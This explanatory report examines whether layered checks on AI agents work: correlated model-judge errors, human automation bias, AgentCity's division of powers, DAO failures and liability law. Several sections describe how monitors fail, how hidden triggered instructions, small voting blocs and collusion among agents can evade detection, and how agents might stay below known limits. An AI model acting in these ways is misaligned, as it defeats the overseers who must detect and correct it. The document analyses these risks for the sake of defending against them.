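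Agreement among a larger panel is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1 percent of items, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

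*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Correlated errors only partly explain this gap, since the vote also gives weaker models the same weight as the best one. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote misses the right answer when too few models choose it.

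### Do different vendors, prompts or roles help?

The benefits office bought its checking agent from a different vendor than its drafting agent. But both vendors may use the same underlying model, in which case the two agents would share the same blind spots. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested whether agents fail together in 18,000 runs in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the runs in which either failed. Using a different model for one of them weakened the link between their failures, but choosing that model from another vendor did not weaken it further.

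The 90 percent figure probably overstates the overlap between two separate reviewers, because the second agent worked from the first agent's output and could inherit its mistakes. The substitute model was also less capable, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a weaker one. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried only one substitute from each kind of vendor, so they do not claim that vendors never matter. Kim and colleagues did find somewhat more shared errors among models from the same company.

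*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) gives some evidence about checkers' roles from 220 runs of a document-processing system on invented companies. One monitor examined a single step and found that the software was reading every document as an invoice. Another compared the documents the system should have received with those it processed, and found some missing. They found different faults because they looked at different evidence. Telling a second copy of a model to act as a critic is not enough alone to make it find different faults.

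| Change | Effect on shared errors |
|---|---|
| Different prompt wording, label order or randomness setting | Almost none: nine judges were still worth 2.15 to 2.18 votes (Kohli) |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Slightly more shared errors: nine judges were worth 1.94 votes (Kohli) |
| A second training run of the same model | Adds about a tenth of an independent judge (Hossain and colleagues) |
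| A different vendor, among leading models | Almost none: correlation of 0.42 between vendors and 0.40 within one (Hossain and colleagues) |
| A different model | Fewer shared failures in all six comparisons (Bhardwaj and colleagues) |
| Adding five weaker models to six leading ones | Raises the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Giving monitors different evidence | They find different kinds of fault (*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*) |

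Mixing strong and weak models reduced shared errors the most, but it did not always improve decisions. On the RewardBench pairs, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves. On 300 pairs testing safety judgements, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent. The office therefore has to test a combination on its own files.

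Adding more copies of the same checker will not help much. If the drafting agent and every checker misread a certain kind of foreign payslip, and such payslips account for 5 percent of errors, then at least 5 percent of errors will get through even with a hundred checkers. One reviewer who can read those payslips could catch those errors.

### How well do people check AI?

People also over-rely on automated output, a tendency known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead people to follow incorrect advice or miss a problem the system did not flag. Most experiments measure how often people follow incorrect advice, because researchers can easily observe someone changing a correct answer to a wrong one.

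In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25 percent threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7 percent of all assessments. Since the AI was often right, the experts must have followed its advice in more than 7 percent of the cases where it was wrong. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

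Expertise appears to help people resist incorrect AI advice. In an identification task reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the American military academy at West Point switched to incorrect AI advice at a rate of 3.9 percent, compared with 9.0 percent for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the studies that found it had used online workers with little reason to care about the answer.

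A caseworker has more reason to care, but she also has other cases waiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. If a caseworker can approve a stop with one click but must write a page of reasons to refuse it, the office is making it easier for her to defer than to disagree.

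An AI reviewer can catch far more errors when it puts in more effort. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts with known errors and could look up a limited number of facts. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and 100 percent with nine. Each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile when more than 4.5 percent of drafts (27/600) contained an error. The benefits office would get the wrong answer from this calculation if it counted only its own time, because a missed error mostly harms the claimant.

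*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Explanations help when the reviewer can check them easily, but otherwise they can make people rely on the AI even more. The caseworker would therefore do better to read the claimant's letters and record a provisional decision before she opens the drafting agent's reasons.

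### Does a second person make each less careful?

People may share fewer blind spots than language models do. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 on the same tasks. But the comparison is biased in favor of people, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most human annotators gave, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

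A second reviewer can also change how carefully the first one works. In a 2023 experiment by Dietlind Cymek and colleagues, 42 people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Those who believed a robot had already inspected the boards found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched for about as long, so those who believed a robot had checked first seem to have paid less attention. Earlier, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulated flight task made about as many automation errors as people working alone.

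These were small laboratory experiments, and a second reader does catch additional cases in some real settings, such as breast-cancer screening. But the jury formula shows how small lapses can cancel the benefit. Suppose a caseworker misses 10 percent of errors alone. If she and a colleague each relax because the other will also look, and each then misses 20 percent, the pair will miss 4 percent if their misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair will miss 12 percent, which is worse than one careful caseworker.

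Reviewers may also notice an error and defer to someone senior. Before Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington in January 1982, ice was distorting its engine readings. The co-pilot pointed out the odd readings to the captain at least five times but did not oppose the take-off. The plane crashed, killing 74 of the 79 people on board. A second reviewer needs the authority to stop a decision and good reason to expect that using it will not harm her career.

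### Two people for one biometric match

The EU's AI Act requires two human checkers for remote biometric identification, such as a system that searches a watchlist for a face seen on camera. Once Article 14(5) applies, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

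Requiring both verifiers to accept a match gives each one a veto, much as the two-person rule does for missile launches. If each verifier wrongly accepts 10 percent of false matches, the pair will accept 1 percent when their errors are independent and 5.5 percent when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Two vetoes also block more correct matches than one. If each verifier wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct matches, the pair will block 19 percent when their errors are independent and 14.5 percent when the correlation is 0.5.

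Two people who verify a match separately can still make the same mistake, because both may compare the same blurred photograph with the same suggested face, next to a score showing that the system is 97 percent confident. The Act's recitals allow both verifiers to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. They also suggest that an automatic log of the two verifications can be enough, and such a log could consist of two clicks a few seconds apart. The organisation could make the verification more rigorous by hiding the score and the first verifier's answer from the second, and by occasionally inserting matches that it knows to be false.

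### Can agents discriminate together if each passes its own controls?

Even good checkers can miss a harm if each examines only one part of a process. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) argue that a bank's lending agents can each pass their own controls while the bank as a whole discriminates. All three work in the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander.

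Their proof is a counterexample with two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. Applicants in one group have short credit histories, known as thin files, so estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. Each agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its estimate and approves the loan if the result reaches a threshold. The control checks only whether two applicants with the same adjusted score get the same decision. Every agent passes this check, even though applicants with thin files get fewer loans.

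In the accompanying simulation, the penalty starts at about 0.3 times the uncertainty. The uncertainty is 0.65 for applicants with thin files and 0.30 for others, so if one applicant from each group had an estimated creditworthiness of 0.5, their adjusted scores would be 0.305 and 0.41. A threshold of 0.35 would reject the applicant with the thin file and approve the other.

The simulation ran 200 such agents for 400 rounds and was repeated 20 times. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41, although no agent failed its control. When a monitor tracked the overall gap and restricted the agents responsible, the gap stayed at 0.052. But the agents were simple formulas that the simulation made steadily more cautious, so the growing gap was largely built in. The monitor also measured the gap immediately and exactly, which no real bank could do. De la Chica Rodríguez and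 colleagues say the simulation illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate effects in real lending.

The example shows that a weak control can miss discrimination, but a more basic limitation is that a single agent of this kind would produce the same sort of gap by itself. Suppose instead that an applicant must pass three agents, which check income, identity and fraud risk, and that the bank lets each agent's pass rates for two groups differ by up to five percentage points. If each agent passes 95 percent of one group and 92 percent of the other, and their decisions are independent, all three will approve 85.7 percent of the first group and 77.9 percent of the second. Each agent's gap of three points is within the bank's limit, but the combined gap is nearly eight points.

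Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be unfair. But no firm could tell from its own records that the other firms were rejecting the same people.

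To make someone answer for collective results, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues use a division of duties that banks call the three lines of defence:

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Operating staff | Own the agents, decide what each may do, run the work and answer for what happens to customers |
| Risk control | Set risk policy, challenge the measurements and oversee how staff restrict or stop agents |
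| Internal audit | Test independently whether the controls are well designed and work |
| Board and senior management | Approve policy, set how much risk the bank will accept and ensure that human overseers stay competent |

Under this scheme, the operating staff would have to answer for the eight-point gap, even though every agent passed its control. Risk control would have to explain why it measured each agent's gap and not the total. Audit should not run the process for changing the agents' rules, because it would then be checking its own work.

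This division is useful only if the groups do not all rely on the same evidence. If operating staff, risk control and audit all use the same dashboard, and it omits the overall gap, none of them will see that gap. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that a bank can adopt the paperwork without the practices it describes, and that a bank testing its own arrangements has an incentive to find that they work.

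### What to measure before counting a second checker

The benefits office can test its checkers by planting known errors in old files and mixing those files with ordinary work. Suppose it plants 200 errors, and the checking agent and the caseworker each miss 20. If they err independently, about 2 errors will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 11 will, so the caseworker, who catches 90 percent of all the errors, will catch only 9 of the 20 that the agent misses. The office most needs her to catch the agent's misses, so it should report how many of those she catches as well as her overall accuracy. It should also count how often each checker objects to a correct decision, since a checker who rejected everything would never miss an error.

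The planted errors need to include cases on which the checkers agree. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, both programs agreed on 90.6 percent of the cases in which the system underestimated a danger. The system settled disagreements cautiously, so few of these errors occurred where the programs disagreed. An office that sends only disagreements to a person would miss the errors that both checkers make.

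The office should also test the caseworker with and without a colleague, to see whether she is less careful when someone else will also check the case. It should record which documents she opened, how long she had, and how often her objections changed the result. If agents can message one another at work, they should be able to do so in the test. Agents can coordinate, as they did in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

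Tests with planted errors cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose giving an audit three grades from 0 to 3, based on who controls the auditor, which components it shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered its evidence. The lowest of these is the overall grade. A checking agent from an unrelated company might score well on control but badly on evidence if it reads only the drafting agent's summary. These grades do not measure accuracy, and unaltered evidence can still be incomplete, so the grades supplement the tests.

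Either vendor can change its model at any time, so the office needs to repeat the tests after each update. If the caseworker catches few of the errors that the checking agent misses, the office should give her the original letters and more time before it pays for a third reviewer who would read the same summary.

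## Can law-making, execution and judgment be divided between agents and people?

The benefits office can test its own checkers, but not agents that belong to other people. When agents with different owners find each other online and work together, no single person can see everything they do. An agent in such a group may plan a task, carry it out and judge its own result. Researchers at the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain for AI agents, call this a "logic monopoly". In April 2026 they published AgentCity, a design that splits the three functions. Agents write the working rules, fixed software executes them, and people judge disputes and set the rules that agents cannot change.

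### Three levels of rules

AgentCity's rules are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed.

The contracts have three levels. People write the foundational contracts, which settle who may take part and what the group is for. People also write the procedural contracts, which set out how to make rules, carry out work and resolve disputes. Agents write only the working rules, which divide a job into tasks and give each task a budget, a deadline and a quality standard. Every agent has a registered human owner, and any agent it creates has the same owner.

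### One rule from proposal to penalty

Suppose agents with fifty different owners share the work of translating letters for benefits offices. One of them has misread 03/04, as the claimant's translation agent did, and another proposes that a second agent must compare every date with the claimant's payslips. Under AgentCity's procedure, the rule would go through these steps:

1. At least five agents sponsor the proposal.
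2. An administrative agent publishes data on past performance. The agents take a straw poll and then debate for up to three rounds, in random order.
3. Each agent ranks all the competing proposals. Every agent has one vote, whatever its reputation or wealth, and at least 60 percent must take part. The winner is the proposal that beats the most others in one-to-one comparisons.
4. Software rejects the winning proposal if it exceeds the budget, needs skills that no agent has, breaks the separation between branches or puts tasks in an impossible order.
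5. Another administrative agent copies the approved terms into a contract template, and software confirms that they match.
6. Agents bid for the date-checking work.
7. The agent that wins the work must submit a fingerprint of its work record before the task can move on.
8. Two programs compare the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern. If it has stopped opening the payslips, they may notice the change, and the contract then freezes the task.
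9. A panel of human judges examines the record and decides whether to release the task or order a penalty.
10. The penalty falls on the agent's owner, who can lose a deposit, some of the agent's reputation or the use of the agent.

The bidding in step 6 follows a formula, with weights that people set:

score = 0.6 × reputation × skill match + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget)

Suppose the budget is €10 a letter. An established agent with a reputation of 0.9 and a skill match of 0.8 asks for €8 and scores 0.512. A newcomer with the same skill match starts with a reputation of 0.5. If it asks for €4, it scores 0.48 and loses. At €3 it scores 0.52 and wins, so a low enough price can make up for having no record.

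The penalty in step 10 deters little if the deposit is small, just as a legal person with few assets gives its owner little reason to take care. A larger deposit would deter more but would also keep out owners with little money.

### Who holds more than one power?

The branches in AgentCity are less separate than they appear in its diagrams. The human panel can freeze work, order penalties and amend the constitution, so the same people can rewrite the highest rules and judge cases under them, a combination Montesquieu warned against. One administrative agent, the Regulator, supplies the evidence for debates, helps check proposals, limits how much work one agent can win and helps update reputations. It therefore takes part in making rules, carrying them out and judging the results.

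The limit on how much work one agent can win is also loose. By default, a single agent can take about 63 percent of all tasks before the Regulator steps in.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) divides the powers differently. Its agents only propose actions. A human policy engineer drafts the rules, two other people must sign them, and a separate layer of software decides whether each proposed action complies. Agents cannot edit the rules, which removes the risk that they vote for bad ones, but people must write a rule for every new kind of work. The paper claims that no other layer can widen what the rules allow, but this depends on the deciding layer receiving truthful inputs, and no machine-checked proof of it exists yet.

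### Does loyalty to owners serve everyone?

AgentCity's central claim is that if each agent answers to its owner, the agents as a group will serve people's interests without anyone directing them from above. An owner who stands to lose a deposit has a reason to repair or withdraw a bad agent. But answering to owners makes agents loyal to them, and what owners want can harm other people.

Suppose the date check costs €2 a letter and prevents one €2,400 loss in every thousand letters. If the agents vote to drop it, their owners save €2,000 on a thousand letters and claimants lose €2,400. The vote could be unanimous because every agent would be doing what its owner wants, and judges would have no breach to punish. The claimants have no vote because they own none of the agents. The people who fund the market could write the check into the constitution, but only if they learn of the errors and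 care about them.

AgentCity assumes that most owners act in good faith and concedes that a hostile majority could take control of law-making. In this example, though, good faith isn't enough, because the owners may sincerely believe that the check is a waste of money.

Giving everyone an agent would not remove the conflict either. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes a building in which agents act for occupants, owners, operators and regulators, whose interests partly clash. The paper proposes placing an independent computer model of the building between the agents' decisions and the equipment. If the landlord's agents outvoted the tenants' agents and turned the heating down below the permitted minimum, the command would not run. This could also protect people who have no agent.

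Ghoroghi treats the model as one more institution that needs auditing, because it can be wrong. He thinks the people it affects are owed reasons, an appeal and a remedy. His approach works best for rules that sensors can check, such as a minimum temperature, but a sensor can't determine whether the date 03/04 is in March or April.

### An experiment without results

No one yet knows whether AgentCity works even for the owners who take part. By April 2026 its designers had registered 25 hypotheses and started their experiments, but had no results to report. They had run only small pilots, with five agents and mock contracts, and left much of the testing to a companion paper. No results appear to have been published by early October 2026.

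The planned experiment puts agents in an economy where they draw on a shared pool of resources and must produce something together. It compares four conditions:

- no rules;
- rules written into the agents' prompts, with no software to enforce them;
- rules that the agents make themselves and contracts enforce, without financial incentives;
- the full design, with deposits, rewards and simulated human judges.

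Each condition runs ten times, with 200 agents and 250 tasks over 200 rounds. The designers instruct 60 percent of the agents to be cooperative, 25 percent to be self-interested and 15 percent to be hostile. In round 100, they add ten agents that avoid work and five that vote as a bloc, remove twenty agents with high reputations and declare that one finished project has failed its audit. A second experiment varies the number of agents from 50 to 1,000, but it includes only the first and last conditions, so it cannot show which part of the design helps or fails as the group grows.

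The designers stated in advance what would count against them. The table gives some of their predictions, none of which is a finding.

| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The full design completes more than 80% of projects | It completes fewer than 50% |
| Agents without rules complete fewer than 40% | They complete more than 60%, so rules were not needed |
| Agents obey contracts more often than prompts | They obey contracts no more often |
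| More than half of the agents take part in law-making | Fewer than 20% do |
| Debate changes how agents rank proposals | Rankings barely change |
| Software finds at least 80% of voting blocs of five or more | It finds fewer than 50% |
| Penalties begin early and then decline | Penalties increase |
| The cost of governance grows more slowly than the number of agents | It grows at least as fast |

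Many possible results would be inconclusive. For example, if the full design completed 65 percent of projects, that would neither confirm nor refute the first prediction. A turnout of 55 percent would confirm the prediction about law-making, even though no vote would reach the 60 percent quorum. With ten runs per condition, the experiment can reliably detect only very large effects. If the software does find 80 percent of voting blocs, the test has only a 55 percent chance of showing it.

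The comparison with prompts also depends on the quality of the prompts. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) found that adding a long written procedure to an agent's instructions helped only when the model had spare reasoning capacity. For leading models, replacing the procedure with a description of what finished work should look like raised one score, for prior authorisation, from 40 to 68 percent. A poorly written prompt could therefore make AgentCity's contracts look better than they are.

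Enforcing rules on agents from outside can work. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a mechanism called a governance graph cut collusion among language models from 50 percent to 5.6 percent. The experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would write good rules themselves.

Even a completely successful simulation would test only part of the central claim. The simulated judges follow fixed rules, so they never tire, disagree or take bribes. The main measures cover production, cooperation and deception among the agents, but not harm to someone like the claimant.

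### Where the designers say it could fail

AgentCity acknowledges that it simply trusts its four administrative agents, which register members, run debates, check proposals and turn approved rules into contracts. The last job is the most sensitive, because whoever controlled that agent and the program that compiles its code could hide an instruction that only a particular input triggers, and the automated checks would miss it. AgentCity's guess is that a human reviewer would catch such an instruction 30 to 50 percent of the time, so at least half could get through.

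Human review is also slow, even when a public record lets the auditor see every link. The designers calculate that a project with 50 small programs, each linked to three others, has 150 links to inspect. At five minutes a link, one auditor needs 12.5 hours, and the project may be over by then.

Small voting blocs can escape detection. The software compares each pair of agents' rankings and flags pairs that are too similar. Five proposals can be ranked in 120 ways, and 100 agents form 4,950 pairs. Even if every agent ranked the proposals at random, about 41 pairs would match exactly, so a strict test would constantly raise false alarms on a short ballot. The planned experiment uses the easiest case to detect, a bloc of five agents with identical rankings. A more careful bloc could agree only on which proposal to put first and vary the rest. The designers accept that blocs that coordinate only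 on important votes may remain hidden indefinitely.

If agents share a model supplier, a tampered model could corrupt the voters and the checkers at the same time. Even without tampering, honest agents may look like a voting bloc because they run on the same model and rank proposals alike. The designers propose using several suppliers, which helps against tampering, but models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes.

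There is no defence if the human judges fail while most agents are hostile. The agents would pass harmful rules, the software would enforce them, and nobody would step in. Bribing the judges could be profitable, although the designers argue that it would be irrational because it would cost 67 to 80 percent of the project's value. On a project worth €700,000 with seven judges, each judge would deposit €100,000, and an attacker would need to bribe five of them for about €500,000. An attacker who stood to gain €600,000 would therefore make a profit of about €100,000.

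Under the default settings, the scheme's fund for governance rewards and insurance would also run a deficit, taking in about $51,000 a month and paying out $98,700. People would have to raise fees or cut payments to close the gap. A rich backer could cover it instead, but might expect favours in return.

### The foundation's larger plan

AgentCity is the smaller of two related proposals. A month earlier, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) set out the NetX Foundation's plan for a whole economy of agents that operate as legally identifiable businesses. The plan has the same three branches as AgentCity. Agents would work inside secure hardware that certifies what they ran, and an independent check would precede the release of any result. Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO". A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members vote on proposals that smart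 contracts then carry out.

Ruan adds more than sixty specialised institutions to the plan, which he derives from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what every society needs. To prevent capture, he puts each overseer in a different institution from those it oversees. This would stop an agent from formally supervising itself, but it would not stop one owner from controlling agents in both institutions. NetX's *VIII. The Social Layer* says that the foundation applied Parsons's framework after the fact, to check that nothing was missing, so the framework is not independent evidence that the design is sound.

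The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it illustrates the plan with an imagined case of settling payments across borders. Ruan admits he has not yet explained why everyone affected should accept a DAO's decisions as legitimate. The foundation also has a commercial interest in the answer, since the economy would run on the foundation's blockchain and token.

Little of this division exists in practice. *Governance by Design* (2026) looked for 64 governance functions in an existing network of AI agents and found 12. The only dedicated law-making body was a hackathon project that weighted votes by how much of a dollar-linked digital currency each voter held.

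### Market rules with outside oversight

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose containing agents in a controlled market where the operators, not the agents, set the rules. They would add three more layers of protection: minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. They expect the layers to work well together only if they fail for largely different reasons.

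Their market could encourage owners to run the date check by charging them for harm to others. Without the check, each letter carries an expected loss of €2.40 (€2,400 divided by a thousand). If owners must pay that amount for every unchecked letter, they will prefer to pay €2 for the check. The claimants benefit without owning an agent or winning a vote. But setting the charge requires knowing the error rate, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

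Tomašev and colleagues also disagree with AgentCity about secrecy. AgentCity's contracts are on a public blockchain, where agents can read them as easily as people can. Tomašev and colleagues would hide some of the triggers for intervention and change them over time, as financial auditors do, because they expect advanced agents to stay just below any limit the agents know about. Hidden triggers are harder to evade but harder to challenge. If the market suspends an agent, its owner needs to learn the reason at some point, at least from a body that can see the trigger.

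When problems spread, automatic circuit breakers would respond in stages, from higher fees or slower access for a few agents to a pause for the whole market. Certified human overseers from several independent bodies could investigate and intervene. The weak point is the central systems, which include a directory linking each agent to its owner. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of agents, could take control of these systems and use the safeguards against others. Their proposal is a research programme, and they say much of it remains undeveloped.

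### Overlapping authorities

Scholars in a different tradition doubt that one constitution should cover everything. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word "polycentric" for metropolitan areas in which many public bodies make decisions independently but take account of one another. Reformers saw this arrangement as wasteful duplication and wanted to merge the bodies. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the reformers' view on American police forces. They found that small and medium-sized departments generally served their neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, while large organisations had an advantage in specialised work such as crime laboratories.

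In the translation market, overlapping authority would mean that no single panel makes every final decision. A data-protection regulator could act on the misuse of a letter, a translators' association could withdraw a company's accreditation, and a tribunal could reopen the claimant's case. If the agents' owners captured one of these bodies, the claimant could still go to another. The drawback is the confusion that Koppell described at ICANN, which had to answer to several parties with conflicting demands.

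AgentCity uses Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources as a checklist, but stretches one of them. Ostrom found that outside governments usually gave lasting institutions at least some recognition of their right to make their own rules. AgentCity turns this into contracts that outsiders cannot override. This protects the agents' rules from interference, even by a regulator acting for people the agents have harmed.

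| Design | Who makes the rules | Who judges | What protects outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCity | Agents make working rules, people make the rest | A human panel | The constitution, if its writers thought of them |
| The foundation's larger plan | A law-making branch, through contracts | Independent checks, then a Judicial DAO | Rules that its institutions adopt for them |
| Market with outside oversight | The market's operators and regulators | Certified overseers and the legal system | Charges for harm, liability and insurance |
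| Overlapping authorities | Several bodies, each in its own area | Several bodies | A choice of places to complain |

### What happened in blockchain organisations

DAOs have divided rule-making from execution for about a decade, so their record is the best available guide to whether such a division lasts. Most give votes in proportion to tokens, which people can buy. *Dissecting the DAO* (2022), by the analytics company Chainalysis, examined ten large DAOs and found that in several, less than 1 percent of token holders had 90 percent of the voting power. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger and colleagues, 2023) studied 21 organisations and found that in most, fewer than ten participants held a majority of the voting power.

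Low turnout makes concentration worse. In July 2024 a group of investors in Compound, a lending service, proposed moving 499,000 Compound tokens, worth about $24 million, into a fund the group had designed. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Compound has 10 million tokens, so only about 13 percent of them were voted, and less than 7 percent were enough to win. The group gave up the plan only after other members objected and negotiated a compromise.

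In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a few moments to obtain more than two thirds of the votes at Beanstalk, a digital currency project, and approved a proposal that emptied the project's funds. Nobody had time to negotiate, and Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The software executed the decision as its rules required. The division of powers had formally held, but one person controlled the law-making and there was no judge to stop the result.

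People have also overridden the software. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the first well-known DAO and drained about 3.6 million units of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. After an informal poll that drew votes representing only about 5 percent of all ether, Ethereum's developers and most of its users agreed to change the shared record, which returned the money to investors. Final authority therefore rested with a group that the DAO's rules did not mention.

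AgentCity would avoid some of these failures. It has human judges, a 60 percent quorum and one vote for each agent. Software agents do not get bored with voting, so the quorum may be easy to reach, although high turnout does not mean that their owners are paying attention. The larger risk is that one person can own many agents. Each agent needs a deposit, which the owner gets back after withdrawing the agent. In an assembly of 100 agents, someone who registered 101 more would have a majority. If the deposit were €1,000, this would tie up €101,000 temporarily but cost little more than the interest.

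Counting owners instead of agents would close this route, or the constitution could cap the votes that any one owner controls. Both rules require knowing when several companies belong to the same person. In AgentCity, the Registrar would be mainly responsible for finding this out, and it is one of the four administrative agents that the designers assume are trustworthy.

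## Who answers and who pays when agents cause harm?

An AI agent may harm someone who never joined the market where it works, so the market's deposits and penalties may not help her. She then has to rely on ordinary law. Courts have several ways to decide who must pay, which differ in what she has to prove and in who bears the loss if a wrongdoer has no money.

### Careless companies

Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on an October discussion in Washington about who is liable for rogue agents. Most claims start with negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant must generally show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. The California Legislature says the state's version makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or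 skill".

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for reasonable care in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Suppose the translation company that misread 03/04 could have checked dates for €400 a year, and the check would have prevented €900 of expected harm. The company was negligent if it skipped the check. If the check had cost €1,000, skipping it would have been reasonable and the claimants would bear the loss.

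### Is an agent like an employee?

An employer must usually pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). The employer is not liable if the employee had gone off on personal business, which judges call a "frolic".

According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by an American law firm, a company would probably fail if it argued that its AI agent was on a "frolic", meaning that the agent was pursuing its own business rather than the company's. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the program can't have business of its own.

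But treating the agent as an instrument can also leave the injured person without compensation. If a human translator misreads a date, she has to prove only that the translator was careless, and the employer pays. If software misreads it, she has to prove that the company was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the software. A company that tested its agent thoroughly might therefore owe her nothing for a mistake that would have cost it €2,400 if an employee had made it. Legislators could remove this difference by requiring courts to judge an agent's work by the same standard as an employee's.

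In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer without treating the chatbot as an employee. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers. The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

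An AI vendor can also be its customer's agent in the legal sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that Workday, whose software screens applicants, was liable for discrimination as the employers' agent. This argument helps victims whose contract is with the customer but who were harmed by a system in which the vendor made the decisive choices.

### Defective products

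Under product liability, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the maker was careless. The standard case is a bottle that explodes because of a flaw in its glass. AI agents rarely fail like this, because every copy of a version is the same. Claimants will usually argue instead that the whole design was defective. Many American courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available, which raises many of the same questions as asking whether the maker took reasonable care.

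American courts have also been unsure whether software is a product at all. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead. The proposed AI LEAD Act would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

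### When one party cannot pay

Suppose a court finds three companies responsible for harm of €1,000,000, in shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the first company is insolvent. Under separate (or "several") liability, each company owes only its own share, so the victim recovers €400,000. Under joint and several liability, she can recover the full €1,000,000 from either of the other two, and the companies then settle up among themselves.

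| Rule | First company pays | Second pays | Third pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares | €0 | €300,000 | €100,000 | €400,000 |
| Joint liability, with the missing share split in proportion | €0 | €750,000 | €250,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Joint liability, where the victim sues the third company and it recovers only the second's own share | €0 | €300,000 | €700,000 | €1,000,000 |

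Companies dislike the rule because it can lead to results like the one in the last row, where the third company was 10 percent responsible but bears 70 percent of the loss. The argument for the rule is that someone has to bear the missing €600,000, and the third company, unlike the victim, was at fault.

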